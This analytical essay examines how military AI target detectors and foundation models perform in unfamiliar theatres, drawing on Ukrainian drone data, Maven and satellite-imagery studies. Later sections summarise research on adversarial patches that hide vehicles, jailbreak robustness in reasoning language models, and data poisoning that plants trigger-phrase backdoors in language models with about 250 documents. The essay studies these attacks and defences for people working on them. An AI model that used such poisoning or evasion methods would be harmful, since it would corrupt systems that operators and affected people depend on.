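Russia appears to have a similar platform. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a defence ministry statement in October that the ministry had given drone developers access to processed combat video and that more than 40 organisations had joined. Such a platform is plausible, since Russian drones film the same war, but the statement includes no figures for frames, hours or accuracy.

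Labelled data on Russian equipment in Ukraine are now plentiful for those who can get access, but elsewhere the objection still holds. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) compares military data with those of the self-driving car company Waymo. Waymo's latest dataset has over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, and Steckler writes that nothing comparable exists for autonomous systems in unfamiliar military environments. The Ukrainian collections match Waymo's in hours, but they cover only Ukraine. The US Navy, which would do much of the fighting in a Pacific war, keeps only "miniscule percentages" of the data that its warships produce, according to an official on its AI task force.

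### What the 70% leaves out

The 70% appears to be a measure of recall. The ministry gives no figure for precision, so the share of alerts that are false is unknown. The system handles about 3,300 streams a day, so one false alert per stream would give analysts about 3,300 to dismiss each day.

Ukrainian developers sometimes report false alarms. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, but doesn't specify whether this is a share of alerts or of all sounds.

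The number of "all enemy targets" is also hard to know, because people have to find the targets first and they miss some. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles appear in a set of videos and analysts mark 800 of them. If the system finds 560 of those 800, its measured recall is 70%. But the 200 that the analysts missed are probably the hardest to see, and if the system finds only 40 of them, its actual recall is 60%.

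The result depends as well on what counts as a detection. If finding a vehicle once in a video is enough, a detector gets many chances. With a probability p of finding it in any one frame, and n independent frames, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If frames were independent, a detector that found the vehicle in only 5% of them would find it at least once in 24 frames, less than a second of video, 71% of the time. The true chance would be lower, because a bush that hides a tank in one frame still hides it in the next. Even so, the same detector can have very different scores per vehicle and per frame. An analyst watching a live stream might need only one good detection, whereas a drone steering itself towards the vehicle needs them continuously.

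The ministry also doesn't describe the test conditions. It says the system works by day and night, but it doesn't break the 70% down by season, altitude or type of target. The figure could be an average of, for example, 90% for tanks on open ground and 40% for infantry in woods.

The 70% figure may be better than it looks. The Avengers team keeps a validation set separate from its training data, and CSIS reports that this set includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. At the time of CSIS's study, the team also reserved some of its automated analysis for footage that people find difficult, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video. A score of 70% on material like that would be impressive, but the ministry does not say which material it used.

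Local labels probably account for much of the improvement over Maven's algorithms, which scored between 10% and 30% in Ukraine in 2022. They may not account for all of it, because the systems are different, the figures are four years apart and neither figure has a published definition. There is no figure for the Ukrainian system outside Ukraine.

### What would change in another war

Footage from Ukraine doesn't cover every terrain, because the country has no jungle and hardly any desert. Peter Kant, the head of Enabled Intelligence, told DefenseScoop that the footage offers "every weather condition, every terrain type", but he was selling it. The table below sketches how two other wars might differ from the one in Ukraine.

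| | Ukraine | Western Pacific | Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Farmland, tree lines, ruined towns | Open sea, islands, jungle | Desert, bare mountains, large cities |
| Targets | Soviet-designed armour, infantry, Shahed drones | Chinese warships, landing craft, missile launchers | Missile launchers, small boats, trucks, Shahed drones |
| Sensors | Mostly colour and thermal cameras on small drones | More radar, satellites and long-range aircraft | More large drones, satellites and radar |
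| Altitude | Often low | Often high, with targets far away | Mixed |
| Weather | Snow, mud, fog | Cloud, heavy rain, glare, sea spray | Heat haze, dust |

Differences in sensors may cause more trouble than differences in terrain. Avengers Labs collects its images with daylight cameras and infrared sensors, so they are of little use to a model that reads radar images. The radar experiments showed that such a model would need unlabelled images from its own sensor. Altitude is a problem even for ordinary cameras. In TNO's tests, detectors that improved on aerial video got worse on video from the ground. A model that can recognise a tank from 100 metres up may not recognise it from several kilometres away.

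Ukrainian data should transfer best when the target is a Shahed. Iran designed this drone and Russia uses it in large numbers, so a force defending a base in the Gulf could face almost the same drone that Ukrainian interceptors pursue every week. The background is often sky, which differs less between theatres than the ground does. If a model trained in the Dataroom failed on Shaheds over the Gulf, that would be striking support for the strong version of the theatre objection.

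Britain could test fairly cheaply, without waiting for another war, whether a ground-target detector trained on Ukrainian data works in other theatres. A company could train a detector on Avengers Labs, score it on the platform's validation set, and then score it on new footage of the same vehicle types at desert and forest ranges. Repeating the second test after adding 10, 50 and 500 local labels would show how much retraining a new theatre requires.

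### Changes of place and season in satellite images

Researchers have studied how location affects a model's performance most thoroughly with satellite images, where they can test one model in many countries. These tests involve civilian tasks, such as identifying crops or buildings, so performance may drop by a different amount when the task is identifying vehicles.

An older benchmark, FMoW-WILDS, tests models on satellite images from different years and regions. *WILDS* (2020) adapted it from a collection that covers more than 200 countries and the years 2002 to 2018. The model has to distinguish 62 uses of land and buildings, such as shopping malls and road bridges. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues took models trained on images up to 2013 and tested them on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. They recorded average accuracy and accuracy in the worst of five world regions,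 which was generally Africa. Africa had more training images than Oceania, which was not usually the worst region, so a shortage of local images cannot fully explain the low accuracy. A good global average can hide poor accuracy in the region where an army is going.

Published scores on such benchmarks are hard to compare. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that a new fine-tuning method made CLIP models more robust on FMoW-WILDS, but it describes the test images as coming from 17 countries kept out of training. Miller and colleagues describe them as coming from around the world and taken in later years, which would mainly test how well a model handles a change of date rather than a change of place. Other benchmarks have similar problems. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) audited 152 papers and found 46 cases in which the reported accuracy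 of the same model on the same benchmark differed by more than ten points between papers. It called for clearer standards for testing these models.

A more useful recent test measured a released model's accuracy outside the country that supplied its labelled data. NASA and IBM pretrained Prithvi-EO-2.0, which has 600 million weights, on a global archive of satellite images. Its crop-mapping version then learned 13 types of land cover from about 5,000 labelled samples, all from the United States. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) applied this version without further training at 37 sites in 12 countries. Average accuracy was 65% at the American sites and 40% at the European ones.

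The model did badly outside the country where engineers had fine-tuned it, despite its broad pretraining. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which engineers tune a broadly trained system to one region. However, the reference maps differ between continents, and disagreements between them could account for some of the 25-point gap.

Much of the loss apparently came from using images taken at the wrong times in the growing season. The model takes three images from different points in the season, because crops that look alike in May may look different in August. When Kolluru and colleagues kept the location fixed and changed the dates, accuracy collapsed if the dates no longer matched the local season. A user could avoid this without new labels by choosing better dates. The lesson for an army is to find out why a model is failing in a new theatre before paying people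 to label data there, since the cause may be as simple as a camera setting or the time of day.

Using broader categories also helped. Merging the 13 types of land cover into 10 raised accuracy at every site, by 8.4 points on average. Similarly, a military model that cannot reliably distinguish a T-72 from a T-90 could label both as "tracked vehicle", which may be enough for an analyst who only needs to know where to look.

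Where local retraining is unavoidable, it may take many labels. Kolluru and colleagues cite a review which found that correcting crop models for a new region typically takes about 3,000 labelled samples per class, far more than the fifty that would make retraining easy. They also cite studies in which features from pretrained models, used without fine-tuning, worked well for American corn and soybeans but performed far worse in Argentina and sub-Saharan Africa, where they had no advantage over simple methods. Crops are an imperfect comparison for tanks, because crops change in appearance as they grow and telling them apart depends heavily on local farming calendars.

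### Models that stay confident when they are wrong

There was little warning when Prithvi failed. When the dates were wrong, it confidently labelled between 12% and 51% of each affected scene, and almost all of those labels were false. The Air Force's missile detector was also overconfident, with 90% confidence and 25% accuracy.

Kolluru and colleagues found a better warning sign. They ran the model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and measured how much its answers varied. This measure of uncertainty rose from good dates to bad ones in all eight comparisons. It requires extra computing, which is easier to provide in a data centre than on a small drone.

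Bad weather causes similar overconfidence. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained models on satellite and aerial images, to which they added simulated cloud and sensor faults. They did not change the location. To measure overconfidence they used the expected calibration error, for which a tester sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence and computes

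ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model whose confidence always matches its accuracy scores zero. The missile detector would score about 0.65.

All the models lost accuracy as the images got worse, and those pretrained on satellite images were no more stable than those pretrained on ImageNet. The satellite models were also more overconfident. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, both groups had errors of about 0.02 in clear conditions, but under heavy simulated cloud the error rose to 0.44 for the satellite models and 0.25 for the ImageNet ones. At the worst level of cloud, the models were right only 15% of the time on average, yet their confidence was almost never too low to answer, so a rule that sent doubtful images to a person would have caught hardly any mistakes. Common corrections for overconfidence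 did not solve the problem.

### Whether similar places help

An army can't label images from every country in advance, so it would be useful to know which places resemble its likely theatre. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, trained models in one country and tested them in another. They measured the loss as

Δ = (accuracy of the foreign model − accuracy of a local model) / accuracy of the local model

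If a model trained in Ukraine scored 45% in the Philippines and a model trained in the Philippines scored 75% there, Δ would be −40%. Comparing the two models in the same place accounts for some places being hard for any model. Maven's published scores do not account for this because they include no score from a locally trained model.

The similarity of two places predicted the loss better than the distance between them. With Flickr photographs, the rank correlation with the loss was about 0.7 for the best similarity measures and 0.42 for distance, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of moves by loss. With satellite images from 25 countries, the best measure reached 0.65. That measure needs only the places' coordinates, because it comes from a model that has learned what different parts of the world look like. Footage from Utah might therefore prepare a detector for central Iran better than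 footage from Iran's green Caspian coast would. The study used modest models pretrained on ImageNet, but an army could apply the method to any detector.

Matching the place may matter less during pretraining. In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on satellite images from individual continents and from the whole world. The model pretrained on European images did best, even on tests from other continents. This seems to conflict with the radar results, in which unlabelled images of the right vehicles from the right sensor helped most. But those images showed the same objects as the test, which is a much closer match than landscape from the same continent. Pretraining on unlabelled images of a region therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do well there.

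Some evidence also suggests that foundation models perform more evenly across places than narrow ones. *GeoBS* (2025) found significantly lower geographic bias in foundation models for satellite images than in models built for single tasks. But foundation models also differ from one another. CROMA was nearly always more accurate than SatMAE but had a much stronger geographic bias. So an army choosing a foundation model for a distant theatre shouldn't rely on average accuracy alone.

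### Small models and frequent retraining

Ukrainian developers have mostly dealt with changing conditions by retraining small models rather than using large ones. CSIS found that they train small models on small datasets so they can run the software on cheap chips and update it quickly. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian startup, provides guidance modules for $300 per drone, according to Steckler. Large vision-language models need far more computing power than such a module has.

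Limited computing power on drones hampers even ordinary detectors. Steckler reports that the best ones for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. If that is a relative loss, a score of 60 in the laboratory becomes 42 on the drone. Systems that combine images with language-based reasoning are still used mostly in simulations and demonstrations. The benchmark scores of large models are therefore a poor guide to what a cheap drone can do today, although they are more relevant to analysts with a connection to a data centre.

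Accuracy is another reason, besides cheap chips, for using small models. The Avengers team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. This is evidence against the idea that broader models are always more accurate, but the CSIS study, which dates from March 2025, gives no scores and doesn't say how large the comprehensive model was or how it was pretrained. A comprehensive model with a few dozen times as many weights might have reversed the result.

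Small models may also have been trained on general web data. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers often build on open-source computer vision models. The company ZIR used open-source data to train a detector that can lock on to vehicles and infantry from a kilometre away. These systems have narrow uses, but some of their ability to recognise objects probably comes from training on ordinary pictures.

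The early history of the Avengers project shows why retraining is necessary even within one country. In 2022 the team trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside major roads, to follow Russian columns. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads and the models lost much of their value. The team switched to drone footage, with new angles, resolutions and object sizes. The enemy and most of its vehicles were the same as before. (Some of the lost value had nothing to do with accuracy, since even a perfect detector is of little use on an empty road.)

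New threats can require quick updates too. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to record enough of its sound to train their model. They then update all the stations remotely. CSIS also says that target recognition models need continual updates as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

Sceptics can fairly treat all this retraining as evidence that the models are brittle, since models that coped with new conditions unaided would not need it. Yet a week is not long, and retraining makes the weak version of the theatre objection look manageable for an army with a steady supply of new footage. Ukraine has that supply because the war has lasted for years and its drones fly constantly. An army in the first week of a Pacific war would need local data just as much but have far less of it, at the time when Manson thought a delay would do the most harm.

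Terminal guidance needs less local data than some other kinds of autonomy. A pilot picks a target, and the software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if jamming cuts the connection. CSIS reports that AI-enabled navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. This figure is separate from the 70% of targets that the Avengers system detects. Because the software follows a target that a person has already chosen, it can do much of its job without recognising what the target is, and it should be easier to move to another theatre. A drone sent to search an area and find its own targets, by contrast, depends fully on recognition.

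A system can also fail in a new theatre for reasons that better training data would not fix, so not every American drone that disappointed in Ukraine is evidence of brittle AI. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to requirements from the early 2010s, for places like Iraq and Afghanistan where jamming was rare. The X2 struggled in Ukraine because Russian forces could jam its radio's fixed frequencies. Skydio needed a different radio, and its later X10D drone can resist jamming.

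### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States has since used Maven on a far larger scale. According to Steckler, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, and Maven sped up their selection. Steckler says Maven has relied mainly on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI than today's large language models, and has only recently added such models.

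An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. Steckler attributes the second increase to smoother workflows for Maven's operators. That increase is good evidence that a foundation model can speed up the work around target recognition, but it doesn't show that the model recognises targets any better.

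The number of strikes doesn't measure accuracy. The total would be 13,000 whether 1% of the targets were misidentified or 10%, but American forces would have struck 130 wrong targets in the first case and 1,300 in the second. The total also includes targets that may have been found in other ways, such as from intercepted messages or prewar lists, and a known air base doesn't test a detector the way a launcher hidden in a ravine does.

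The total does show that Maven could support a large campaign and that commanders were willing to use it. It also suggests that processing speed was no longer the main limit, because 13,000 strikes in 38 days is about 340 a day, well below the 5,000 the official said the system could handle. At 5,000 targets a day, the time people have to check each one becomes a concern. Fifty analysts each working ten hours a day would have six minutes per target.

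To judge Maven's accuracy, outsiders would need a random sample of its identifications, including those that people rejected, and a later check of what was really there. Separate results for buildings and mobile launchers would be especially useful. Even an excellent score would do little to settle the theatre objection. Maven's training data had emphasised deserts from early on, so Iran resembled that data more than most places where the United States might have fought a major war.

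## When the enemy changes what the system sees

An enemy who learns what makes a detector fail can do it to every vehicle on purpose. This is the main difference between war and the changes of place, season and sensor described so far, such as snow, which happen whether or not they make the detector fail.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of tanks in the open and 40% of tanks under a certain kind of net, and the enemy has put a tenth of its tanks under such nets. The detector finds 89.5% of them overall. If the enemy discovers the weakness and covers all its tanks, the detector finds 40%, although its score in each condition is the same as before. An ordinary test measures the average loss, E[L(f(x), y)], where f(x) is the model's answer for image x, y is the right answer and L is the penalty for a mistake. Against an enemy, the quantity that matters is

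E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is a change to the image and the maximum runs over all the changes that the enemy can make. A good average guarantees little about this worst case. But how bad the worst case is depends on what the enemy can change. Many laboratory attacks alter any pixel in the finished image. An army hiding a tank can alter only the tank and its surroundings, before a camera it doesn't control takes the picture.

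Camouflage, decoys and altered vehicles are much older than machine learning, and they work on people as well as on models. A camouflage net causes covariate shift, as snow does. A good decoy causes concept shift, because the correct label for an image that looks like a tank is now "no tank". A camera cannot distinguish a perfect decoy from a real tank, but a second sensor might show that the decoy's engine is cold.

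An optimised input is a pattern that a computer has adjusted repeatedly until a model makes a mistake. It may look like meaningless blotches to a person. Poisoning is tampering with the training data before the model is in use. It can leave a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. An ordinary test will miss the backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger.

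### An aerial detector with 780 local images

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested a way for users with few labelled images to defend against optimised patterns. Their detector was YOLOv3, an older narrow model pretrained on overhead pictures of cars. They fine-tuned it on 780 images from a camera above a side street and tested it on another 63. The attacker placed a pattern on a car's roof to hide the car from the detector.

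The defence, also called ARMOR, reuses the boxes people have already drawn round the cars. After ordinary fine-tuning, the program blacks out everything outside the boxes and puts a patch of random colours on each car, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself and ignore odd markings. Training on blacked-out images alone caused many false alarms, because the detector learned to classify anything not black as a car, so the last phase mixes the original images back in.

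The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present. Users normally count a detection when confidence is above 0.50.

| Version of the detector | No pattern | Pattern made for the pretrained detector | Pattern made for this version | Printed pattern on a real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
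| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the detector better at finding cars but left much of the weakness inherited from the pretrained version. An attacker who knew only that version could still push the fine-tuned detector's confidence below the threshold. ARMOR prevented this without extra labels, which is encouraging for armies with little data. When Wang and colleagues tried other attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, the most effective one lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48.

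However, the confidence scores make ordinary fine-tuning look worse than it was. Against the pattern made for it, the fine-tuned detector had an average precision of 0.95 out of 1, and ARMOR had 0.97. Average precision is high when cars receive higher scores than everything else, even if all the scores are low. A user who lowered the threshold could therefore have detected most of the cars on this street with few false alarms. Much of this result was due to simulated weather in the fine-tuning images, since a version without it had an average precision of only 0.27. But a user would have to know about the attack to choose the lower threshold, which might cause more false alarms elsewhere.

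ARMOR also had a drawback under natural shift. In a test on toy cars with motion blur, its confidence without any pattern was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. With a printed pattern, ARMOR's confidence was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.23. An army would therefore have to judge how often the enemy will use such patterns before choosing the defended detector. The study covers civilian cars and a small detector, so it doesn't show how well the attack or the defence would work on a foundation model.

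### Patterns outside the laboratory

Attackers also face distribution shift, because a pattern optimised on a computer must work after printing, in changing light and from an unknown distance. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that printed patterns cut a detector's score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. But the placement that worked best in simulation did not work best outdoors.

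Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, set more realistic limits on the pattern, restricting it to colours that a particular printer could produce, a size that would fit on a vehicle's flat panel, and detail coarse enough to be visible from altitude. Their physical test detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out success rates below 13.3%, including the 12.1% rate found in simulation. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from putting an object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. In Wang's study, by contrast, random patches did much less damage than optimised ones.

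These results suggest that optimised patterns are a real threat to a fixed camera above a street, but a more doubtful one to a drone several kilometres away. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier work in which patterns meant to hide vehicles became less effective with distance. For now, an army may benefit more from an ordinary camouflage net, which doesn't require knowing which model the enemy uses.

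### Size and reasoning in image models

Larger image models resist some deliberate changes better. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They shifted colours, laid geometric shapes over pictures, pasted in objects, and used standard sets of corrupted images and artistic renditions. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the percentage of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. They fitted

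ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(weights)

On this estimate, attacks succeed 12.5 percentage points less often against a model with ten times as many weights, but only half a point less often against one trained on ten times as many images. The choice of images also seems to matter. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. They succeeded slightly more often against models trained on about 155 times as many. The formula can't separate the effects of size and data very reliably, because large models usually have large training sets and the 36 models also differ in design.

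None of these attacks was optimised against the model under test, so they test something closer to simulated snow and obstruction than to an attack by a skilled opponent. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2 coped well with blur, compression and the loss of colour, but that a standard optimised attack ruined its performance, even though the changes could be too small for people to notice. Using a larger model does not reliably help even against ordinary changes, since *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that larger CLIP models were generally less robust to them than smaller ones.

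Vision-language models can also reason before they answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested whether this helps, using 200 pictures that earlier researchers had altered to fool other models. Some of the models tested had been through adversarial training, in which developers include attacked images in the training data. The table compares the models' accuracy when they answered at once with their accuracy when they first reasoned step by step.

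| Model | Adversarial training | Original pictures, at once | Original pictures, with reasoning | Altered pictures, at once | Altered pictures, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
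| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The three LLaVA models chose from 30 answers and the two larger models from 1,000, so accuracy is comparable only within each row. The larger models, with 90 billion and 72 billion weights, lost more than half their accuracy on the altered pictures, while the model with heavy adversarial training lost none. Reasoning helped that model as much on altered pictures as on the originals, but it helped Llama little, probably because reasoning cannot correct a mistake if the part of the model that processes the image has already lost the evidence. McDonald and colleagues also cite a test of OpenAI's o1 in which more reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

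These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. The attacker altered the images after they were taken, which an enemy on the ground usually can't do. Even so, the results show that a user cannot infer from a model's size or its accuracy in snow that it will resist optimised inputs.

### Size and reasoning in language models

Maven now includes language models, and an enemy can plant misleading text in documents or messages that an analyst feeds to them. The evidence on language models is separate from that on images, and somewhat more favourable to reasoning as a defence. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason. In many tests the success rate of attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute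 Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues found the same benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning steps.

Size alone is less dependable. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples than small ones but more computing power.

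Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing power each side needed. When the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker had this advantage at every model size they studied, but it shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computing power than defending it. Simple attacks may still work, since *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models greatly increased the computing power needed for optimised attacks but barely slowed simple ones.

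### How much poisoned data a large model needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether huge training sets dilute what an enemy slips into them, using language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained 72 models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

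About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no protection. For the 13-billion-weight model, the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

where 1,680 is the average length of a poisoned document in tokens (words or pieces of words) and 260 billion is the length of the whole training set. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

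A larger training set therefore makes poisoning easier in one sense, because it gives an enemy more places to insert the same 250 documents. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, or whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

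The study tested only language models, so it doesn't show that 250 doctored photographs would make an image model overlook a tank. The number needed could be much higher or lower.

### The case against commercial models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that armed forces take on new weaknesses when they build on commercial foundation models. These models learn from public web pages, which an enemy can alter. The enemy can also access many of them, through published weights or a paid service, and so practise attacks on the model underneath a military system. Fine-tuning on secret data may not help, because an attack that works on the public model can also work on the military version.

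Their other main concern is traceability. Military and safety-critical engineering normally requires a record of where every component came from, so that inspectors can check for tampering. No such record exists for billions of web pages, or for all the people who labelled data and rated the model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models, and they suggest assessing whether armed forces could build their own. They add that such models would still make mistakes and could leak training data through their answers.

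The poisoning results, published a year later, strengthen the argument about public data, at least for language models. ARMOR offers some support for the argument about shared weights, because a pattern made for the pretrained detector also worked against the fine-tuned one. The pretrained detector was not a foundation model, but an army that fine-tunes a public image model should test whether patterns made for the public model also work against its own version.

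The paper overstates the findings when it says research has shown that it is "always possible" to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models. An attack that transfers to many models need not work every time or survive printing, and ARMOR made transfer much harder. Keeping a model secret does not stop an enemy from tampering with its training data. Much of Ukraine's training footage shows Russian vehicles, so Russian forces control part of what the cameras record. If a decoy fools the person labelling the video, it enters the training data as a real tank. Nothing suggests that this has happened on a large scale, but it could affect even a military that trains only on its own recordings.

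### Raising the enemy's costs

Supporters of foundation models can reply that a defence doesn't have to be perfect if it makes deception difficult enough. A model with broader features may recognise a tank by its tracks when a net hides the turret, and TNO's snow and obstruction tests partly support this idea. For inputs optimised to fool a model, there is better evidence for adversarial training than for making the model larger.

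Using several sensors is probably a better defence. Suppose a disguise works 60% of the time against each of a colour camera, a thermal camera and a radar. If the results are independent, it fools all three only 0.6³, or 22%, of the time. A printed pattern may have no effect on a radar, but multi-spectral camouflage would make the true figure higher. The benefit also depends on how the system combines the sensors. If any one of them can raise an alert, the enemy must fool all three, but a 5% false-alarm rate for each becomes about 14% for the system. If all three must agree, there are fewer false alarms, but the enemy only has to fool one.

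With rapid retraining, each trick is less valuable because it may work for only a few weeks. Ukrainian developers already retrain in response to new camouflage and decoys. But someone must first notice the deception. An army can't label a tank that neither its software nor its analysts have found, so the training data will lack the examples needed to defeat a successful disguise.

The reply's last point is that people are deceived too. This is clearly true of camouflage and decoys, which armies designed to fool people, but much less true of changes aimed at models. In Zimmerli's study, six people classified pictures overlaid with a pattern of geometric shapes. Their accuracy stayed above 93% however strong the pattern was, while the best models' accuracy fell to about 87% at the strongest setting. Zimmerli and colleagues cite other work, though, in which some optimised images also fooled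 people.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) reject average human performance as a standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. They prefer the thresholds used in safety engineering. The lowest rating on the scale they give allows a system to fail in up to 10% of the cases where it has to act. Applied directly to finding targets, that limit would disqualify the Ukrainian system that detects 70% of them, but also the soldiers who scored 84% in the comparison with Maven. Comparing software with people therefore remains useful for deciding whether it improves on current practice, as long as both face the same deception.

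It should not be the only test, because software mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of human analysts, who may notice different things. A thousand drones with the same weights will tend to fail on the same pattern. A person checking alerts won't catch a pattern that hides a vehicle, because it produces no alert. An army could reduce the risk by using detectors with different designs and training data, and by having analysts regularly search a random sample of the footage in which the software found nothing.

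## Planning and forecasting where there are few precedents

The data objection looks strongest in planning and forecasting, because money and labellers cannot produce more wars. An army may need a detector to find a T-72 thousands of times, and every vehicle that somebody labels makes the next one easier to find. But a commander who wants to know whether the enemy will attack this week has hardly any cases to learn from. One recent benchmark of military decisions, built from real conflicts since 1945, has 136 scenarios, less than half the number of photographs that TNO used to teach a model 18 types of vehicle.

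### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay made the best-known version of this argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), having set out its steps in a Brookings Institution essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They start by treating machine learning as an inexpensive way to make predictions, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from available data. Recognising a tank is a prediction in this sense, and so is estimating where a column will be tomorrow.

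A decision takes more than a prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay divide it into data, prediction, judgment and action, where judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth. In the notation of decision theory, a commander looks for the action a with the highest value of

Σ p(s | data) × u(a, s)

where s runs over the possible situations, p is the probability of each, and u is the value of taking action a in situation s. Machine learning can supply p, but somebody has to supply u. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 10% chance that it is a bus. If destroying a launcher is worth 1 and destroying a bus costs L, a strike is worthwhile only when 0.9 is more than 0.1 × L, so when L is below 9. No amount of drone video will reveal L.

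Economists expect people to want more butter when bread gets cheaper. Similarly, as AI makes prediction easier, the good data and clear judgment used with it should become more valuable. Both are scarce in war, because information in combat is unreliable and people on the same side often disagree about what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies that rely more on AI will also depend more on people, and they sort military tasks as follows.

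| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A tank detector in a new theatre belongs in the top right cell. Planning and strategy fill the bottom row.

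The last step is that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. The opponent can do this by fooling the sensors, dragging the war out, or attacking the public's support for it.

### Surprise and changed contexts

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, has applied similar reasoning to surprise attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), he accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but argues that it will not eliminate strategic surprise. In 1962 the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. Some of his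 examples appear in a shorter piece, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026).

Brenner's other examples are weaker evidence against AI. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. Both times, people dismissed information or an idea that was available to them. A model that would run the unwelcome wargame for a few dollars might have helped. Brenner answers that AI cannot open a closed mind, which is true, but that is a problem with the people receiving the advice rather than with what a model can learn.

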